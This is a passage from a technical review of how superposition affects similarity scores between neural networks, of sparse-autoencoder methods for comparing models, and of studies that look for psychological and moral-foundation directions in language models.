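Column k of the matrix A is the direction of feature k. Two networks with the same features have the same z for every item, but each has its own A. The dot product between the activations for items i and j is

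yᵢ·yⱼ = (Azᵢ)ᵀ(Azⱼ) = zᵢᵀ(AᵀA)zⱼ = zᵢᵀGzⱼ

The Gram matrix G = AᵀA lists the dot products between the features' directions. If the directions were orthogonal and had length 1, G would be the identity matrix, and the similarity between two items would depend only on their features. In superposition, some off-diagonal entries are not zero, so an item with only feature 1 and an item with only feature 2 may look similar in one network and opposed in another.

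RSA, in the form that Liu and colleagues analyse, correlates the two networks' tables of these dot products. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between the two tables after centring each network's activations. Liu and colleagues prove that with many items, both scores tend to

Tr(G₁G₂) / √(Tr(G₁²) Tr(G₂²))

where G₁ and G₂ are the two networks' Gram matrices. Tr(G₁G₂) multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, so this is the cosine between the two Gram matrices, treated as long vectors.

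The proof assumes that the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance 1. Multiplying matching entries of the two tables gives (zᵢᵀG₁zⱼ)(zⱼᵀG₂zᵢ). Averaging over the items j replaces zⱼzⱼᵀ with the identity matrix, leaving zᵢᵀG₁G₂zᵢ. Averaging that over the items i gives Tr(G₁G₂). This result contains no feature values, so the score depends only on how each network arranges its features. Without these assumptions, RSA and CKA can differ. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), they agree near a perfect match but need not agree elsewhere, because they discard different information from the tables.

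The pentagon from the 2022 toy models shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two networks each arrange the same five features as a regular pentagon in two dimensions, one in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Every pair of features is then adjacent in exactly one of the two pentagons. Adjacent directions are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.31, and non-adjacent directions are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.81. Each of the 20 off-diagonal entries therefore contributes 0.31 × (−0.81) = −0.25 to Tr(G₁G₂), or −5 in all, while the five diagonal entries contribute 5. The score is exactly 0, although the networks represent identical features and a later layer could read each one as long as few are active at once.

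### Independent arrangements

Liu and colleagues next calculate the score to expect when two networks arrange the same features independently, with every entry of A₁ and A₂ drawn at random with mean zero and variance 1. Tr(G₁G₂) equals the sum of the squared entries of A₂A₁ᵀ. This matrix has m² entries, each a sum of n independent products, so the expected total is m²n. For a network compared with itself, the total is about mn(m + n). The expected score is therefore about

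m²n / (mn(m + n)) = m/(m + n)

which is close to m/n when there are far fewer neurons than features. Two networks that encode the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons each would score about 0.09.

The features may still be recoverable despite the low score. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, guarantees exact recovery from a random projection of n features onto m neurons if at most k features are active at once and m is at least some multiple of k ln(n/k). With 10 of 1,000 features active, k ln(n/k) is about 46, so 100 neurons may be enough, though the exact multiple is not known.

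The score is low partly because there are too few neurons, but also because a random matrix stretches some directions more than others. Even with 1,000 neurons for 1,000 features, where there is no superposition, the formula gives only 0.5. If the rows of each matrix were orthogonal and equally long, the expected score would be exactly m/n, which reaches 1 when there are as many neurons as features.

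The simulations matched these predictions. Liu and colleagues generated 16,384 items with 1,000 features, with 2 to 64 active at once, and averaged the scores over 200 pairs of random projections. RSA, CKA and linear regression all gave lower scores as the number of neurons fell. Regression scores fall because the neurons of one network capture only m of the n dimensions in which the features vary. On average, a fraction m/n of the variance of a randomly weighted neuron in the other network lies in those dimensions, so with 100 neurons regression would explain about 10 percent of that variance. Scores also kept rising with the number of neurons well beyond the number needed to recover every feature.

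### Fewer shared features, higher scores

Differences in compression can make a similarity score rank pairs of networks in the wrong order, which Liu and colleagues call rank inversion. They gave each network 1,000 features, let the two networks in a pair share between 70 and 100 percent of them, and varied the number of neurons in the second network. Some pairs that shared only part of their features scored as more similar than pairs with identical features, because the second network in the identical pairs had fewer neurons.

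For random projections, the expected score is approximately

u × √(m₁/(m₁ + l) × m₂/(m₂ + l))

where l is the number of features in each network and u is the fraction they share. With 50 features active at once, the first network in the simulation had about 450 neurons and the second had between 150 and 450. Two networks with identical features but 450 and 150 neurons would score about 0.20. Two networks with 450 neurons each would score 0.22 even if they shared only 70 percent of their features. A researcher who ranked the pairs by score would therefore conclude that the second pair had more in common.

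### Matching and regression

Some measures compare individual neurons instead of items. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, examined soft matching, which pairs the neurons of two networks to maximize the average correlation between partners. If each neuron in one network represents one feature, and each neuron in the other mixes n features equally, the best pairs correlate at only 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. If both networks put two features on each neuron but group them differently, with (1, 2) and (3, 4) in one and (2, 3) and (4, 5) in the other, the best pairs share one feature and correlate at 0.5.

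Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy models from different random starting weights, each with 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The models in each pair arranged their shared features differently. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model. Matching the autoencoder units instead of the neurons raised the scores sharply for the models with 16 and 32 neurons, to nearly 1 for those with 32. It lowered the scores for the models with 8 neurons, perhaps because the two models in each pair had few features in common.

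The results were similar but less consistent in image classifiers trained from different starting weights. Matching autoencoder units raised the score in both layers tested of a vision transformer. In ResNet50, it raised the score in a deep layer but lowered it in an intermediate one. Longon and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layer has simpler features with less superposition, so the autoencoder's errors lowered the score more than separating the features raised it.

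An autoencoder can raise the matching score even without superposition, because the 1/√n formula does not require more features than neurons. Suppose one network gives features A and B a neuron each, and another rotates them by 45 degrees across two neurons. The best matches correlate at 0.71, and an autoencoder that undid the rotation would raise the score to 1.

Linear regression can undo a rotation by itself, so an improvement in its predictions is better evidence. Longon and colleagues found that one network's autoencoder units generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. In scans of people looking at natural photographs, the autoencoder units also improved predictions of activity in the higher visual areas, by 13.9 percent for ResNet50 and 3.5 percent for the vision transformer. These figures are for one participant, and the other three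 showed similar patterns.

However, predicting one network's autoencoder units from the other's worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons in every case except the toy models with 32 neurons. If both autoencoders had recovered the same features, predicting units from units should have given the highest scores. Longon and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that accumulate when both networks' activations go through an autoencoder.

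### Recovering features from larger models

Liu and colleagues first tested recovery in simulations with 1,024 known features. They trained pairs of networks, starting from different random weights, to compress and then recover these features. As compression increased, the raw activations of the two networks looked less alike, but the recovered features of one network still explained nearly all the variance in the other's neurons until there were too few neurons for recovery. Because the training used the true features as its target, this tests whether recovered features can reveal hidden overlap more than it tests whether autoencoders can recover them. Ordinary autoencoders, which are trained only on the activations, recovered part of the lost agreement.

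The researchers then compared 630 pairs of layers from the image models DINO and CLIP on 50,000 photographs, and found higher scores for autoencoder units than for neurons. The abstract also mentions language models, but this experiment used only image models. The training of each pair of autoencoders rewarded units in one model that could also reconstruct the other model's activations, which directly encourages the agreement that the experiment measures.

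Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures for language models in *SharedSAE*. They trained one dictionary of 32,768 features for four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder into the dictionary and its own decoder out of it. On new text, the features active in one model explained an average of 75 percent of the variance in another model's activations, compared with 80 percent of the variance in the first model's own activations. For all twelve pairs of source and target models, the features explained more of the variance than the best linear map (with an offset) between the raw activations. Superposition would produce this pattern, because a linear map cannot fully separate superposed features.

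The comparison gives the shared dictionary an advantage because converting one model's features into another's uses information about the target model's activations at each token. In a shorter training run, replacing that information with one fixed scale per model lowered the explained variance from 60 to 55 percent.

Training also matters. Without the reward for reconstructing other models, the explained variance across models fell from 60 to 4 percent, while each model's reconstruction of its own activations hardly changed. The correlation between models in how strongly a feature was active fell less, from 0.87 to 0.70, although the training still made the models choose their active features together. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct each model's activations well without finding a code that transfers between models. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their training optimises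 two of their three criteria for shared features. The training does not directly target the third, which is whether a feature's description also fits in other models.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by using separately trained autoencoders. They pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most, then compare the geometry of the two sets of directions. For one pair of middle layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, a score for how well linear maps can align the two sets was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and the RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. These scores are for a favourable selection of pairs. They typically kept only about a fifth, after dropping features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces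 and pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Lan and colleagues' RSA score is some evidence against the assumption that the networks arrange their features independently. Their method compares the distances between feature directions, and for directions of equal length these distances depend only on the Gram matrix. Independent arrangements would have given a score near zero, so the score of 0.195 suggests that the two Gemma models arrange their matched features in related but far from identical ways.

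Prieto and colleagues found that words that often occur together receive related directions. Two models trained on similar text would learn similar patterns of co-occurrence, so one would expect some relation between their feature directions, and they might arrange many features alike. If their Gram matrices were identical, RSA and CKA would give a score of 1 however strong the compression. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that independent random projections are the worst case.

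The assumption that features are uncorrelated and vary equally matters just as much. If feature k has variance vₖ, the n in m/(m + n) becomes an effective number of features,

(Σvₖ)² / Σvₖ²

which equals n only when all the variances are the same. Suppose ten of 1,000 features have activations ten times as large as the rest, so their variance is 100 times as large. The effective number of features is then about 39, and two networks with 100 neurons would score about 0.71 instead of 0.09. Correlations between features also reduce the effective number. But strong features dominate the score, so two networks that had only those ten in common would also score about 0.71.

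At least one of these assumptions seems false for real language models. In *From Associations to Activations*, the similarities between nouns in one model correlated at 0.74 with the average similarities from seven others. If the models had ten times as many equally strong features as dimensions and arranged them independently, the expected correlation would be about 0.2. Superposition does not make these models look unrelated, but it could still hide weaker features that they share.

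### Could the improvement be an artefact?

Autoencoders usually have many more units than the layer has neurons, and some similarity scores rise with width even when two networks have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level of CKA grows with the ratio of dimensions to items. For d independent dimensions of equal variance and N items, it is about d/(N + d). Two unrelated networks with 100 neurons each, compared on 1,000 items, would therefore score about 0.09. Two networks that share the same 1,000 features, each storing them in 100 neurons, would get the same score with unlimited items. With 10,000 items, replacing 1,000 neurons with 8,000 equally variable autoencoder units would raise the chance level from 0.09 to 0.44.

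Shuffling the items of one network, as in the Mantel test, gives the chance level directly, because it leaves each network's width and variance unchanged. If researchers report the best score over all pairs of layers, they should also take the best score in each shuffle, because deeper networks have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues found that after this correction, CKA no longer showed clear convergence between vision and language models as they grew, but the overlap between each item's nearest neighbours in the two networks still did.

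This result matters because Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models look more alike partly because they need less compression. If width and depth caused the trend, superposition would have nothing to explain. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend. The chance level of the maximum may come from a different layer than the best real match, and it grows with the effective number of dimensions. In the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers compared fixed layers instead, using the preprocessing from the original work on convergence, the trend with language-model size kept its sign. Whether larger models become more alike in their overall geometry is therefore still open.

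Shuffling cannot rule out every artefact. An autoencoder is nonlinear, and regression on enough nonlinear functions of a network's activations may predict another network better even if none of those functions corresponds to a feature. A suitable control is an autoencoder with random weights and the same width and sparsity. Longon and colleagues include one, but for matching they compare random units in one network with trained units in the other. Random units are unlikely to match trained ones individually, so this control is easy to beat. It is more informative for regression, where the random units are only used to predict neurons.

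Two networks can also agree because they process the same input. In language models, any encoding of the current word will predict part of another model's activations. Running the same analysis on untrained networks would show how much agreement arises this way. Good reconstruction by the autoencoders does not rule out this explanation, since they can reconstruct untrained networks well too. Lan and colleagues' autoencoders explained 63 to 80 percent of the variance in a version of Pythia-70M whose weights were random except for the word embeddings, compared with 70 to 82 percent in the trained model.

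Autoencoders can also make networks look more different than they are. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders from different starting weights on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, and only 30 percent of the features had a close match in the other autoencoder. A similar percentage for two different language models would therefore not be evidence that their features differ.

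The most direct test would use simulated networks that share a known fraction of their features. A method that recovers features correctly should give scores near 0 for networks that share none, and its scores should rise with the shared fraction regardless of compression. Liu and colleagues varied this fraction for raw activations, but their simulations with autoencoders used networks with identical features, so a method that inflated every score would appear to succeed. The test should also include correlated features, because networks that rely on different but correlated features can look alike, as Dujmović and colleagues' image classifiers did.

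## Do related psychological and moral concepts share directions?

Psychologists have long faced a similar overlap problem. They can't observe anxiety or sadness directly, so they infer them from behaviour, such as answers to a questionnaire. People who score high on an anxiety scale also tend to score high on a sadness scale. The two emotions may have something in common, or some people may score high on both because they agree with almost any statement. The methods psychologists developed to separate these explanations also work for directions in a language model.

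### Traits and methods

A latent construct is a property, such as anxiety, that researchers infer from several things they can observe. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it is only weakly related to measures of different constructs. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed testing both at once by measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

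For a language model, the traits are concepts and the methods can be prompt formats. Suppose a researcher extracts directions for anxiety and sadness from questionnaire statements, and again from short stories. Each direction has a squared length of 10 and is a sum of orthogonal parts. In the first scenario, the squared lengths are 3 for the emotion, 6 for the format and 1 for noise. In the second, the format has no effect, and the format part is replaced by a component common to both emotions, also with a squared length of 6. The cosine between two directions is the squared length of the parts they share, divided by 10.

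| Directions compared | Format effect | Common component |
|---|---|---|
| Same emotion, same format, new prompts | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Different emotions, same format | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Same emotion, different formats | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Different emotions, different formats | 0.00 | 0.60 |

A researcher who used only one format would find reliable directions and a cosine of 0.60 between anxiety and sadness in both scenarios. With a second format, the researcher can tell them apart, because if the format causes the overlap, anxiety from questionnaires is closer to sadness from questionnaires (0.60) than to anxiety from stories (0.30), and the measurement fails Campbell and Fiske's test. Real data may contain both effects. The cosine between different emotions in different formats then estimates the common component, and the increase in cosine when the formats match estimates the format effect.

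This check only detects artefacts that differ between formats. Subtracting the same control set from all four directions, or comparing anisotropic vectors without centring them, creates an artefact that raises every cosine in the table and looks like a common component.

### Human traits in models' answers

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, applied Campbell and Fiske's table to the answers of 18 models. They gave each model two questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, that measure the same five personality traits. To vary the respondents, they combined 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

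Base models, which are trained only to predict text, failed the test. In the three sizes of Llama 2, the average correlation between the two measures of a trait was about zero. Models with further training to follow instructions did better, especially large ones. For GPT-4o the average was 0.90, which was 0.48 higher than the average correlation between different traits. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it was 0.84, but different traits also correlated at about 0.56, a gap of only 0.28. That could reflect a tendency to give socially desirable answers to everything. Both measures are questionnaires in which the model rates statements, so they differ less as methods than a questionnaire and a story would.

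Factor analysis looks for a few latent variables that could explain the correlations among many items. In its simplest form, the answer to item i is

xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

where F is the latent variable, or factor, λᵢ is the item's loading on it and eᵢ is an error. If F and every xᵢ have a variance of 1 and the errors are independent of F and each other, items i and j correlate at λᵢλⱼ. Three items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would therefore have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. People's answers to a personality questionnaire usually form several groups of correlated items, which psychologists interpret as traits.

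These groups often don't appear in models' answers. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared how 365 people and three GPT models answered a 60-item questionnaire that measures six traits. The people's answers largely followed the expected groups, with one extra factor. The factors for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were mostly arbitrary, and the first factor in each consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreement counts against the trait. Those items measure different traits and share only their scoring, so their grouping is a method effect. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made the analysis impossible.

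Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire does not measure the same traits in these models as in people, and that the models may not have such traits at all. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. Each model's roughly 400 responses differed only in the random choice of words and the setting that controls how random that choice is. If one person took the test 400 times, the answers would also vary mostly at random, and factor analysis would probably not recover the structure of human personality. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a model resembles a population more than an individual.

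The models they tested are old, but *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) cites several 2025 studies that found similar problems. In one, models agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Lin also warns that training models to be agreeable may push all their socially desirable answers towards the top of the scale, which would create a single general factor.

Even if a model's answers have no sensible factor structure, its activations may still encode the concepts. Factor analysis depends on correlations across respondents, while shared directions are a matter of angles within one model. Suppose we read the score for concept i from the activation vector h as the dot product dᵢ·h. If the activations have covariance matrix Σ across personas, the scores for concepts i and j have a correlation of

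dᵢᵀΣdⱼ / √(dᵢᵀΣdᵢ · dⱼᵀΣdⱼ)

The correlation between scores on dᵢ and dⱼ is guaranteed to equal the cosine between these directions only if the activation coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but scores on them correlate at 0.8 if the two coordinates do. A model could therefore represent anxiety and sadness with perpendicular directions and still predict that anxious people are often sad.

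### Sixteen psychological scales

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, compared both the answers and the activations of 14 language models with data from 272 Taiwanese students. The students had completed seven questionnaires on empathy, mood, peace of mind, personality, self-image, life satisfaction and loneliness. The 114 items form 16 subscales, such as extraversion or negative mood, which give 120 pairwise correlations. The models were Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

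To find a direction for each subscale, Hsu and colleagues wrote prompts containing answers to all 114 items. They set the answers on the target subscale to the maximum or the minimum and randomized the rest. The model then responded in character to 20 open-ended questions, such as how it spends a weekend, and the researchers averaged the residual stream over the tokens it wrote. Ten sets of random answers gave 200 responses for each setting, and the direction was the difference between the high and low averages. Each subscale had its own low setting, so no shared control could inflate the cosines between directions.

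Hsu and colleagues then used the Mantel test to compare the cosines between the 16 directions with the students' correlations. The agreement was 0.66 for the instruction-tuned Qwen 14B, 0.42 for Qwen 7B and 0.37 for Llama 8B. No base model exceeded 0.14, and the base version of Qwen 14B reached 0.13. The 0.66 is somewhat favourable because they chose the layer where agreement was highest. At a fixed depth of about 60 percent of the layers, it was 0.51.

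Similar wording could explain some of this agreement, since items about loneliness and low mood might use related words. Hsu and colleagues used two measures of how similar the items' texts were and removed the effect of that similarity with partial correlation. No model's agreement fell by as much as 0.03.

This control does not account for the wording of the responses. A model playing a very lonely person and one playing a person in a very bad mood will probably both write gloomy sentences. Because the activations come from those sentences, the directions could be similar because the texts are. That would still show that the model can infer which traits go together in people, but the traits themselves might not share directions. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having every persona process the same text.

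Shared questionnaires may also explain some of the agreement between the students' correlations and the instruction-tuned Qwen 14B's cosines (a method effect). Of the 120 pairs, 18 consist of subscales from the same questionnaire, with the same instructions and answer scale, and these subscales tend to cluster in both measures. Repeating the comparison with the other 102 pairs would show how much this contributes to the agreement.

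The near-zero results for base models are also hard to interpret. In another experiment, Hsu and colleagues gave the models a student's answers to one questionnaire and asked them to answer the other six as that student would. The base Qwen 14B produced correlations that followed the human ones but were exaggerated by 28 percent, even though its directions barely matched the human pattern. The model may represent the relations between traits in some other way, or it may not stay in character when it answers open-ended questions.

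### How a probe can exaggerate structure

Hsu and colleagues also trained probes on the activations from the questionnaire-completion task to predict a student's answers to items from the other questionnaires. The probes used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. In nine models, including two base models and the smallest instruction-tuned one, the correlations between the predicted scores matched the human pattern well, with Mantel correlations of 0.73 to 0.84, but they were 38 to 77 percent stronger than in the human data.

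The probe itself can cause this exaggeration. Suppose two traits have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5, and the activations contain a measurement of each with independent noise of variance 1. The noise attenuates the correlation between the measurements to 0.25. But each measurement also carries some information about the other trait, so the best prediction of each trait uses both measurements, which makes the predictions more alike.

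The calculation is easiest with the sum and the difference of the traits, each divided by √2. The sum has a variance of 1.5, the difference has a variance of 0.5, and measurement adds noise with a variance of 1 to each. The best prediction therefore keeps 1.5/2.5 = 60 percent of the measured sum but only 0.5/1.5 = 33 percent of the measured difference. The predicted sum has a variance of 0.90 and the predicted difference 0.17, so the predicted traits correlate at (0.90 − 0.17)/(0.90 + 0.17), or about 0.69. Noise thus makes the predictions more correlated than the traits themselves, even though it makes the measurements less correlated.

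Hsu and colleagues confirmed the effect with synthetic data. They generated scores for 272 artificial people from the human correlations, used random matrices to turn the scores into activations, added noise and applied the same type of regression. The recovered correlations were 3 to 11 percent too strong with little noise and 39 to 56 percent too strong with the most noise.

The synthetic data also show that the probes' Mantel correlations are weak evidence about the models. At every noise level, the recovered pattern matched the human one with a correlation of at least 0.97, although a random matrix contains no information about psychology. The regression had learned the pattern from the scores it was trained to predict. A model that merely kept the student's answers in its activations could therefore produce a high Mantel correlation too. The directions from the high and low prompts avoid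 this problem because they are calculated without the students' scores.

To correct the probe results for each model, Hsu and colleagues estimated the noise from the reliability of those directions, which they acknowledge is only a rough substitute. For the instruction-tuned Qwen 3B, the expected exaggeration was 48 percent, more than the 38 percent they observed. By their formula, that implies a reliability of only about 0.1. This model's directions had a Mantel correlation of 0.03 with the human data, but with so much noise the correlation would have been close to zero even if the true directions had matched the human pattern well.

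### Six moral foundations

According to Moral Foundations Theory, human moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns. Reblitz-Richardson studied six of them in OLMo-2 1B: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe to separate 32 moral sentences from neutral ones matched in length, structure and topic. In a middle layer, the six probe directions had an average pairwise cosine of 0.26, and every pair fell between 0.19 and 0.33. As a check, probes were trained the same way for six unrelated properties, such as tense and register, and their average cosine was 0.013.

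The common component appears to develop during training. The average cosine was 0.06 in the untrained network, rose to 0.34 within the first 5,000 steps, and then declined slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000.

Reblitz-Richardson warns that neutral sentences with accidental moral content raise the cosine, but gives no figure. The increase is surprising, because moral content in both sentences of a pair should partly cancel out. But if the faulty neutral sentences are similar across foundations, they could have the same effect as the shared control set, which raised the cosine for the unrelated properties to 0.53.

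With so few sentences, the directions are also noisy. Reblitz-Richardson drew 200 new samples with replacement from the same 32 pairs and retrained the probes. In layers 6 to 15, the new directions had an average cosine of a little over 0.8 with the originals, which Reblitz-Richardson counts as stable. However, directions from two separate sets of sentences would agree less. If probe directions behave like averages, a cosine of c between resampled and original directions implies a reliability of about 2 − 1/c², which is 0.51 for c = 0.82. Correcting for attenuation would then roughly double the average cosine between foundations, from 0.26 to about 0.5, but leave the average for the unrelated properties near zero, so noise cannot explain the difference.

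Reblitz-Richardson's replication comes close to a trait-by-method table. Reblitz-Richardson derived new directions in the larger OLMo-2 7B from a published set of moral vignettes, using five vignettes per foundation. Each foundation's new direction had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the direction derived for it from the original sentences. The vignette directions for different foundations were much closer to each other, with cosines of 0.42 to 0.62 depending on the layer. Anxiety and sadness showed the same pattern in the scenario with a strong format effect.

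Two features of the design probably exaggerate the contrast. Five vignettes give very noisy directions, which lowers the agreement between the two sets, and a shared neutral baseline raises the cosines within each set. Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive agreement for all six foundations as evidence that the directions reflect the model's own representations, but a component common to all moral text would also produce it. Comparing the care direction from one set with the loyalty direction from the other would show whether anything specific to each foundation carries over.

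Moral Foundations Theory also predicts two groups of foundations, with care, fairness and liberty protecting individuals and loyalty, authority and sanctity binding communities together. To test whether directions were more similar within these groups than between them, Reblitz-Richardson compared the predicted split with every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such splits in total, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, and the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The observed p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80.

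The effect sizes are more informative. In the same middle layer, the average cosine was 0.265 within the predicted groups and 0.260 between them. If the model organises the foundations this way, the effect on these directions is very small. A theory with eight foundations in two groups of four would allow a proper test, because there are 35 such splits and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.03.

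### Tracing moral foundations with sparse autoencoders

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied five of these foundations, omitting liberty, in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They extended the published vignettes to about 200 per foundation. Their control vignettes describe violations of social norms, meaning behaviour that is odd or rude but not immoral. These are a stricter control than neutral text because, like the moral vignettes, they describe someone breaking a rule.

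Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. This test on a different kind of text checks convergent validity, and the evidence for it was weak. At the best layer for each model and foundation, the base models' median AUROC for separating moral posts from posts about social norms ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. The paper's description of the foundations as highly separable is therefore too strong, though the poor results could partly reflect the difference between tidy vignettes and real posts.

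Yu and colleagues found some separation in all their base models, whereas Hsu and colleagues found almost no human-like geometry in theirs. A likely reason is that Yu and colleagues measured activations while the model read a finished text, which does not require it to play a character. Instruction tuning had mixed effects on the separation, increasing it for care in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, but reducing it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B.

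Yu and colleagues did not find the two predicted groups either. They measured the distance along the relevant direction between posts about two foundations, in units of the typical spread within a foundation. Loyalty and authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 units apart in all 14 models. Sanctity was separate from the others in 12 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, though not the same 12.

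This roughly agrees with Reblitz-Richardson's cosine similarities. In the middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, loyalty and authority were the closest pair, and care and sanctity had the lowest average similarity to the other foundations. Since two different methods produced a similar arrangement, the arrangement is less likely to be an artefact of either method. However, the small distance between loyalty and authority could also mean that those directions did not transfer well to Reddit posts.

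Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders in four of the models to see what the directions consist of. In each layer they examined, they selected the ten features whose directions were closest to each foundation's direction. They then found the web texts that activated each feature most and had GPT-5.1 describe the pattern. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the features for care included separate ones for physical suffering and emotional distress, and those for authority included ones for government regulation and roles in a hierarchy. Each foundation direction is therefore probably a mixture of narrower features.

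Some of these features may track vocabulary more than morality. One authority feature in an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B responds to mentions of governments and national leaders, which need not involve a moral judgement. The descriptions also do not show whether two foundations overlap because they share features. A direct test would compare the number of features listed for both loyalty and authority with the number listed for both loyalty and an unrelated concept.

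### Is the common component moral or emotional?

Moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, so the common component in Reblitz-Richardson's directions could represent emotion. Comparison with the unrelated properties cannot rule this out, because only one of them, sentiment, is emotional, and an emotional component would raise the average cosine only if several of them contained it. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study lacks a control set of emotional but nonmoral concepts, each with its own matched neutral sentences.

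Unpleasant content is probably not the only reason the five moral foundations overlap, though the evidence is indirect. Yu and colleagues scored their vignettes with VADER, a program that rates texts from −1 to 1 by their positive and negative words. The averages for the foundations ranged from −0.19 to 0.21, compared with 0.01 for the social-norm vignettes, so the moral vignettes were not consistently more negative.

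Emotional intensity is still a possible explanation. The scores varied much more within each foundation (standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.31) than within the social-norm vignettes (0.13). This suggests the moral vignettes contained stronger emotional words, both positive and negative. The feature for emotional distress also shows that at least part of the care direction is emotional.

The common component might not be specific to morality or emotion. The six moral foundations belong to one domain, while tense, topic and grammaticality were chosen to have little in common. Six kinds of weather or six sports might also have an average cosine of 0.26 if each were contrasted with matched neutral sentences. If they did, the moral result would only show that concepts from the same domain resemble each other.

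Varying morality and emotion independently, as Ait Hou and Hwa did with words and senses, could separate their effects. For example, "The will gave both heirs equal shares" is about fairness but hardly emotional, while "The storm terrified the hikers" expresses emotion without a moral topic. If fairness and loyalty directions from unemotional sentences still had a cosine well above that of six related nonmoral concepts, their common component would probably be moral. If that component almost disappeared, and directions for fear and joy had a similar cosine with the original moral directions, emotion would be the better explanation.

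## What evidence shows that features are really in superposition?

If the directions for "fairness" and "loyalty" still overlap after a researcher has corrected for prompts, averaging and wording, they meet only the interference condition for superposition. Both features must also be recoverable, and only a count of recoverable features can show that the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

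Two features' directions can overlap even when a layer has enough dimensions to keep them orthogonal, and probes can still read both features exactly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector that a feature adds to the activations from the vector that a probe uses to read it. Suppose a layer with two dimensions adds (1, 0) when a text is about cats and (0.6, 0.8) when it is happy. These vectors have a cosine of 0.6. The dot product with (1, −0.75) is 1 for the cat vector and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the happy one, while the dot products with (0, 1.25) are 0 and 1. The two probes read both features exactly, even when both are present, because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's vector. The features' own vectors need not be orthogonal to each other.

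### Two features in one dimension

When features outnumber dimensions, the result depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues, in their survey of superposition, give an example with two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network stores both in a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It is wrong only when both features are present, because h is then 0 and the decoder reports neither. This happens with probability p². Each feature has a variance of p(1 − p), so the share of variance that the decoder explains is

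R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder can only multiply h by a constant and add an offset. If each feature has variance v, then h has variance 2v and its covariance with f₁ is v. The squared correlation between h and f₁ is v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2, so a linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

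In larger layers too, the R² values from a linear decoder add up to at most the number of dimensions if the features are uncorrelated and vary equally. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the average R² is at most 0.1, so a low R² from a linear probe is not evidence that a feature is absent.

Garg and colleagues prove that a single linear map can read exponentially many features if few are active at once. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but they measure success differently, by the size of the error on each input. For example, a feature that is 1 in one text per thousand and 0 in the rest has a variance of about 0.001. A readout with a typical error of 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.01, so its R² is far below zero. But a threshold at 0.5 would still correctly classify the feature as present or absent almost every time. Researchers who count readable features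 therefore need to say whether they mean R² or classification accuracy.

Linear probes also need more dimensions as texts contain more features at once. With k features active, the required number of dimensions grows almost as k², compared with k for decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations. Adding an offset and an activation function to the probe does not help much when the decoder has to succeed on every allowed input, including those like f₁ = f₂ = 1, where the ReLU decoder fails.

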